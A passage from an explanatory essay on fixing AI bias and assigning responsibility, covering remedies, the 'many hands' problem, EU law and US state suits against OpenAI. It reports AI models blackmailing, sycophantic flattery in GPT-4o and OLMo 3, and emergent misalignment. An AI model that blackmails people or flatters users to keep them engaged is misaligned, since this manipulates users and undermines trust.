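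They also checked whether reading about good AIs protects a model against emergent misalignment, and found that it did not.

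## Where should the fix be made, and who should answer for the harm?

Anthropic reduced blackmail by its models without establishing for certain what had caused it. This was possible because finding the cause of a harm is separate from finding where someone can fix it most cheaply and safely. Who had the duty and the power to prevent the harm is also a separate question.

The answers can differ, as a test of language models on care records shows. Rickman took 617 real records of people in long-term care and made a second version of each, changing only the pronouns and other gendered words. According to *Sex and gender in digital mental health*, Google's Gemma model summarized the two versions differently. Its summaries of the male versions kept the objective language about cognitive decline and fracture risk, while its summaries of the female versions described the same facts as emotional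 sensitivity and anxiety. Meta's Llama 3 did not show this difference.

Suppose a care service uses Gemma. The clinical facts were identical, so the cause lies in how Google made the model, though the comparison can't separate Gemma's data from its objective or architecture. The easiest fix is probably for the care service to switch to Llama 3, which requires no training. Both organizations may be responsible for the harm, since Google could have run this test before releasing the model and the care service could have run it before relying on the summaries. A social worker who sees only the finished summary could not have run it.

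### Comparing the fixes

| Fix | Cost | Possible side effects | Does it need group labels? | Risk of treating only the symptom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect, relabel or filter data | High for collection, lower for filtering, plus retraining | Privacy harms, loss of text by minorities | Often | High if the objective keeps producing the problem |
| Change the objective | Retraining and tuning | Lower overall accuracy | For most robust losses | High if the labels are wrong |
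| Change the architecture | Often many training runs | Hard to predict | To compare designs | High if the labels are wrong |
| Compress less | More memory | Fewer devices can run the model | To find the damage | High if the original model had the disparity |
| Add an instruction | Almost nothing | May affect harmless requests | No | High, since the weights stay the same |

Hooker argues that changing a model's design can be "less burdensome than comprehensive data collection." Real-world data are messy, and developers can't reliably anticipate which features will cause harm. Her argument is strongest when a design choice has caused the damage. If heavy pruning has made a model worse for a small group, pruning less will usually be easier than collecting data on thousands more people from that group.

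Face recognition shows both the benefits and risks of collecting new data. Prospect's *How to make better algorithms* reports that better data improved results on darker faces. IBM built a new dataset with images from Bollywood films. Google, however, allegedly sent contractors to American cities to photograph dark-skinned homeless people in exchange for $5 gift cards.

Filtering existing data is cheaper but can remove text that should be kept. Blocklists, for example, discard text containing certain words. OECS, an encyclopedia of cognitive science, cites evidence that they remove a disproportionate amount of text by and about minorities, including the language that LGBTQI+ communities use to discuss sexual health.

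Hiding a sensitive attribute from the model often fails as well. *Getting Beyond 'Minimizing Harms' of Algorithmic Systems* (Johnson, 2023) describes a recruitment tool that Amazon developed in 2014. Amazon removed markers of identity, but the tool had learned from ten years of employment data in a male-dominated industry. Any remaining sign that an applicant was a woman lowered her score. *Bias in the Machine* warns that models can infer such stand-ins for a sensitive attribute even when developers have complete and reliable labels.

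Sometimes it helps to give an algorithm access to race. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine a college whose applicants need recommendations from high-school teachers, some of whom underrate students of one race. Only an algorithm with access to race can learn that these students earn better college grades than their letters suggest, and adjust its predictions. But discrimination law often restricts the use of race, so the most effective technical fix may be legally risky.

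Group labels are hard to get. Partnership on AI's *Fairer Algorithmic Decision Making and Its Consequences* explains that many organizations put privacy first and collect such data only when the law requires it. People who report their own group often give incomplete or unreliable answers, and some developers guess the group from other information instead. Partnership on AI's *Eyes Off My Data* lists wrong guesses as a harm. Using a robust loss instead of collecting more people's records does not avoid the difficulty of getting labels if the loss needs them. A fix that needs no labels during training usually still needs some afterward to check whether the gap has closed.

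The best argument for fixing data is that a dataset can stay in use after the models trained on it are retired. Suppose correcting a set of labels costs $400,000 once, while adjusting the objective costs $50,000 for every new model. The costs are equal at eight models, and correcting the labels is cheaper after that. Bad data can also carry over from one model to the next, as OpenAI found when mentions of goblins in one model's responses ended up in the next model's training examples.

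This argument, however, works only for faults that don't depend on the model. A hospital that labels patients by illness instead of cost improves its records for every model later trained to find sick patients. But a rebalanced or relabeled dataset may suit only one network, as the experiments with FairFace and face recognition suggest.

Changing the objective makes the most sense when the unwanted behavior is hard to find in any example, as with OLMo 3's sycophancy. When the problem is a small group's low weight in the average loss, rebalancing often works about as well as a robust loss, so a developer can usually choose whichever is easier. Either method can lower accuracy for people outside the group.

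A new architecture is seldom the first thing to try, even when the architecture is the cause. A recruiter whose model makes less use of applications in the middle of a prompt can't redesign the transformer, but can shuffle the applications, run the model several times and average the results. Each application then appears in a favored position in some of the runs. The model still has the position bias, but it no longer works against the same applicants every time.

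Undoing compression is simple but uses more memory. A model with 7 billion weights takes up about 2.6 gigabytes at 3 bits per weight and 7 gigabytes at 8 bits, which may be too much for a cheap phone. Undoing compression also can't remove a disparity that the model already had before it was compressed.

Adding an instruction takes the least work and has an immediate effect, as when OpenAI told Codex to stop mentioning goblins unless they were relevant. But the habit stays in the weights and can return whenever someone uses the model without the instruction. An instruction is therefore acceptable as a temporary measure, or when one company controls every use of the model, but it is a poor fix for weights that anyone can download.

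### Many hands

When several organizations could have prevented a harm, each can blame the others. *Accountability in a computerized society* (Helen Nissenbaum, 1996) analyzes this as "the problem of many hands," a term Dennis Thompson had used for public officials in 1980. Nissenbaum adopts the view that people are to blame for a harm if they caused it through a faulty action. When many people build a system, the last person to act before the harm may have made none of the important decisions.

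Nissenbaum found this problem at four levels. A company may have no one responsible for all development decisions, and its teams write different parts of the program. The program also depends on other programs. Finally, the fault may lie in the hardware or in how it fits together with the software.

*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, applies her analysis to machine learning. Different people may define the task, collect the data, choose the architecture, train the model and monitor it after release. A company may also start from a pretrained model that was itself built by many people. The model's makers designed it for general use and may never have tested the company's specific use, so each side can say that the other should have checked. The paper nevertheless treats tracing such harms as a technical challenge that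 people can address, rather than as impossible in principle.

Nissenbaum also warned that people excuse errors as inevitable "bugs" or blame the computer. She compared blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting, since the bullet is part of the cause but has no intent. Cooper and colleagues think machine learning makes these excuses more plausible, because some errors really are unavoidable. They imagine a skin cancer detection model that is 94 percent accurate, as its developers promised. The developers can then describe every missed tumor as an expected error.

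Average accuracy can hide poor performance on a small group. If a tenth of the patients have dark skin, and the model is right about 76 percent of them and 96 percent of everyone else, its overall accuracy is 0.1 × 76 + 0.9 × 96 = 94 percent. The model meets its specification but is wrong about nearly a quarter of the patients with dark skin. People chose the average as the measure and decided that 94 percent was good enough.

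Blaming chance is a similar excuse. Cooper and colleagues cite evidence that changing only the order of the training examples can noticeably alter how well a tumor detector works. A developer can't predict which order will produce a bad model, but can train several models, compare how well they work for each group, and decide which one to release.

Cooper and colleagues distinguish accountability, or stepping forward to answer for one's actions, from liability, or compensating the victim. When many people contribute to a system, blame is hard to establish, and victims can be left uncompensated as if the harm were bad luck. Cooper and colleagues therefore favor strict liability, under which those best placed to prevent the harm must compensate victims even if no one proves they were at fault.

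This proposal would spare a court from having to determine whether the photographs or the loss function caused a missed tumor. But the court would still have to decide who was best placed to prevent the error. That can be hard when a hospital fine-tunes another company's model, because the company knows more about the model and the hospital knows more about the patients.

### "The model only reflects society"

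Developers sometimes defend a biased model by saying that it reflects the society that produced its data. They are claiming both that the bias came from the data and that they are not to blame for it. The first claim is often false, since models can amplify the imbalances in their data, and compressing a model can shift errors between groups without any new data.

Even when a model reproduces its data faithfully, it doesn't follow that its developers are blameless. "Algorithms do not build themselves," Kleinberg and colleagues write, and they call the human choices of outcome, inputs and training sample the weak point of every algorithm. The cost records behind the health-care algorithm accurately reflected an unequal society, but the algorithm's developers chose to predict cost. Developers also decide whether to release a model. OpenAI released its flattering GPT-4o update even though some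 expert testers thought it seemed slightly off.

Data also reflect the people and companies that produce them, not only society at large. In *Studying Up Machine Learning Data*, Miceli, Posada and Yang (2021) argue that researchers should talk less about bias and more about power, and should examine the historical inequities, labor conditions and points of view that go into a dataset. For example, if a company writes the instructions for the workers who label its pictures, the labels partly reflect that company's choices.

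The defense is more persuasive when no better data exist. Johnson suggests that every employment record in the technology industry's history may be biased against women. If so, a company can't find unbiased records by searching harder, and it did not create the inequality by itself. It can still change the objective, limit what the system decides, or leave the decision to people. It is responsible for that choice even if it bears little blame for the inequality.

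People who blame the data aren't always trying to escape responsibility, either. Cooper and colleagues point out that many computer scientists attributed unfairness to biased data and took this as a reason to develop training methods that cope with such data, when they could have treated unfairness as an unavoidable property of machine learning.

A developer can fairly reply that others have some control. A data supplier may be the only party that knows how it found the people in a dataset and who labeled them. A deployer decides what happens with the model's output. Data Smart Schools' *Deb Raji on what ‘algorithmic bias’ is* (2021) describes research on judges in Kentucky, who more often overruled a recommendation to grant bail when the defendant was Black. Retraining the model would not have stopped the judges from doing this.

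Johnson recounts another case, from the University of Southern California, where the communications scholar Mike Ananny joined a task force on software that watches students during remote exams. The software made more errors about students with dark skin. Ananny found that people could locate the failure in several places:

- the data and models
- the assumption that every student has a quiet room
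- teachers who accepted the software's warnings without question
- a university that had come to rely on large classes and little labor.

He argues that this choice affects who has a legitimate claim to fix the problem. A failure only in the data is a matter for the vendor, but if the failure is also in how the university teaches, students and the public have a say.

Users control their own requests, and some deliberately work around safeguards. But Cooper and colleagues warn that companies can scapegoat users for an unclear or misleading product, and they cite accidents involving Tesla's Autopilot. A user who can't see the training data, change the objective or test the model on other groups has little power to prevent a disparity.

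### What European law requires

The main duties in the EU's AI Act concern high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or form part of a medical device, and cover both the training data and the finished model's performance. Providers must use training data that are relevant and sufficiently representative, and must look for and correct biases that could lead to discrimination. They must also ensure that the system reaches an appropriate level of accuracy and state that level in the instructions for use.

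These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now begin on December 2, 2027, for uses the Act lists, including hiring, and on August 2, 2028, for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

The amendment also addresses the shortage of group labels. Providers of high-risk systems may already process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity or health, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The amendment extends this permission to companies that deploy these systems, and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not work. They may not share the sensitive data with anyone else, and must delete it once they have corrected the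 bias. The amendment does not require those newly included to look for bias.

Several rules cover AI systems that more than one company has worked on. If a company turns someone else's AI system into a high-risk one, it becomes the provider and takes on a provider's duties. The original provider must then supply documentation, disclose known limitations and ways the system can fail, and give the new provider access for testing. The original provider is exempt if it clearly stated that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. These rules are among those postponed.

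Providers of general-purpose models, such as the ones behind chatbots, have had separate duties since August 2025. They must document how they made the model, inform companies that build on it, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce large-scale risks. The July amendment did not postpone these duties, and Tech Jack Solutions confirmed that the EU's AI Office could still begin enforcing them on August 2, 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the amendment expanded the Office's enforcement role.

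A new ban, which applies from December 2, 2026, comes closest to addressing cause. It covers systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Providers may not sell a system intended for this. They also may not sell a system without adequate safeguards if its "design, training, architecture, capabilities or user-facing functionalities" make such output foreseeable and reproducible. A regulator therefore doesn't have to show which of these is responsible. The European Union suggests safeguards that include cleaning the data, training the model to refuse, and filtering its output.

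Compensation falls under a different law, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) on defective products. It covers products that companies put on the market after December 8, 2026, and counts software as a product. Member states must add it to national law by December 9. By June, only about a third had published draft laws, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). If a state is late, injured people could have to wait, because they generally can't enforce a directive against a private company until national law includes it.

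Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The injured person does not have to prove that the manufacturer was at fault, but normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. If technical complexity makes this excessively difficult, the court must presume the defect or the causal link once the person shows that it is likely. The manufacturer can then try to prove otherwise. A patient whose cancer a model missed would not need to show whether the training data or the loss function caused the error.

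The directive also limits how far companies can pass responsibility to one another. If a hospital-software company builds a defective model from another firm into its product, an injured patient can claim full compensation from either company, and whichever pays may seek a share from the other. The model's maker is not liable if the defect came from the design of the larger product. A third party's mistake does not reduce a company's liability to the patient, though the patient's own fault can. A company escapes liability if the scientific knowledge of the time was not enough to discover the defect. Published research on how pruning can harm small groups makes that defense harder to use.

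However, the directive compensates only for death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), and damage to property or personal data files. It does not cover discrimination, so a job applicant rejected by a biased model would have to rely on other laws.

### The state suits against OpenAI

American states have brought their cases mainly under consumer-protection law. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, 2026. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* lists ten counts, including strict liability for a defective design, strict liability for failing to warn, negligence and deceptive practices. None alleges faulty training data. However, according to State AG Report's *Florida AG Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*, the state accuses OpenAI of collecting information from children under 13 without verified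 parental consent.

Eight more states filed separate suits on October 14: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Iowa alleges that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to harm themselves or others (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), the states' main allegations are that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and simulate compassion so that users would trust it and spend more time with it, and that the company misled consumers about safety and did not adequately disclose known risks.

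These accusations concern design and warnings, not faulty training data. The states want penalties, damages and court orders that would make OpenAI change ChatGPT. OpenAI replies that it already has protections for young users, including parental controls and reminders to take breaks, and wants to work with states on industry-wide rules.

If ChatGPT is too agreeable, users' ratings may be part of the reason, as OpenAI suspected they were for its 2025 update. The states' claims depend little on whether those ratings count as data or as part of the objective, because OpenAI chose to collect them, decided how much weight to give them and released the resulting model.
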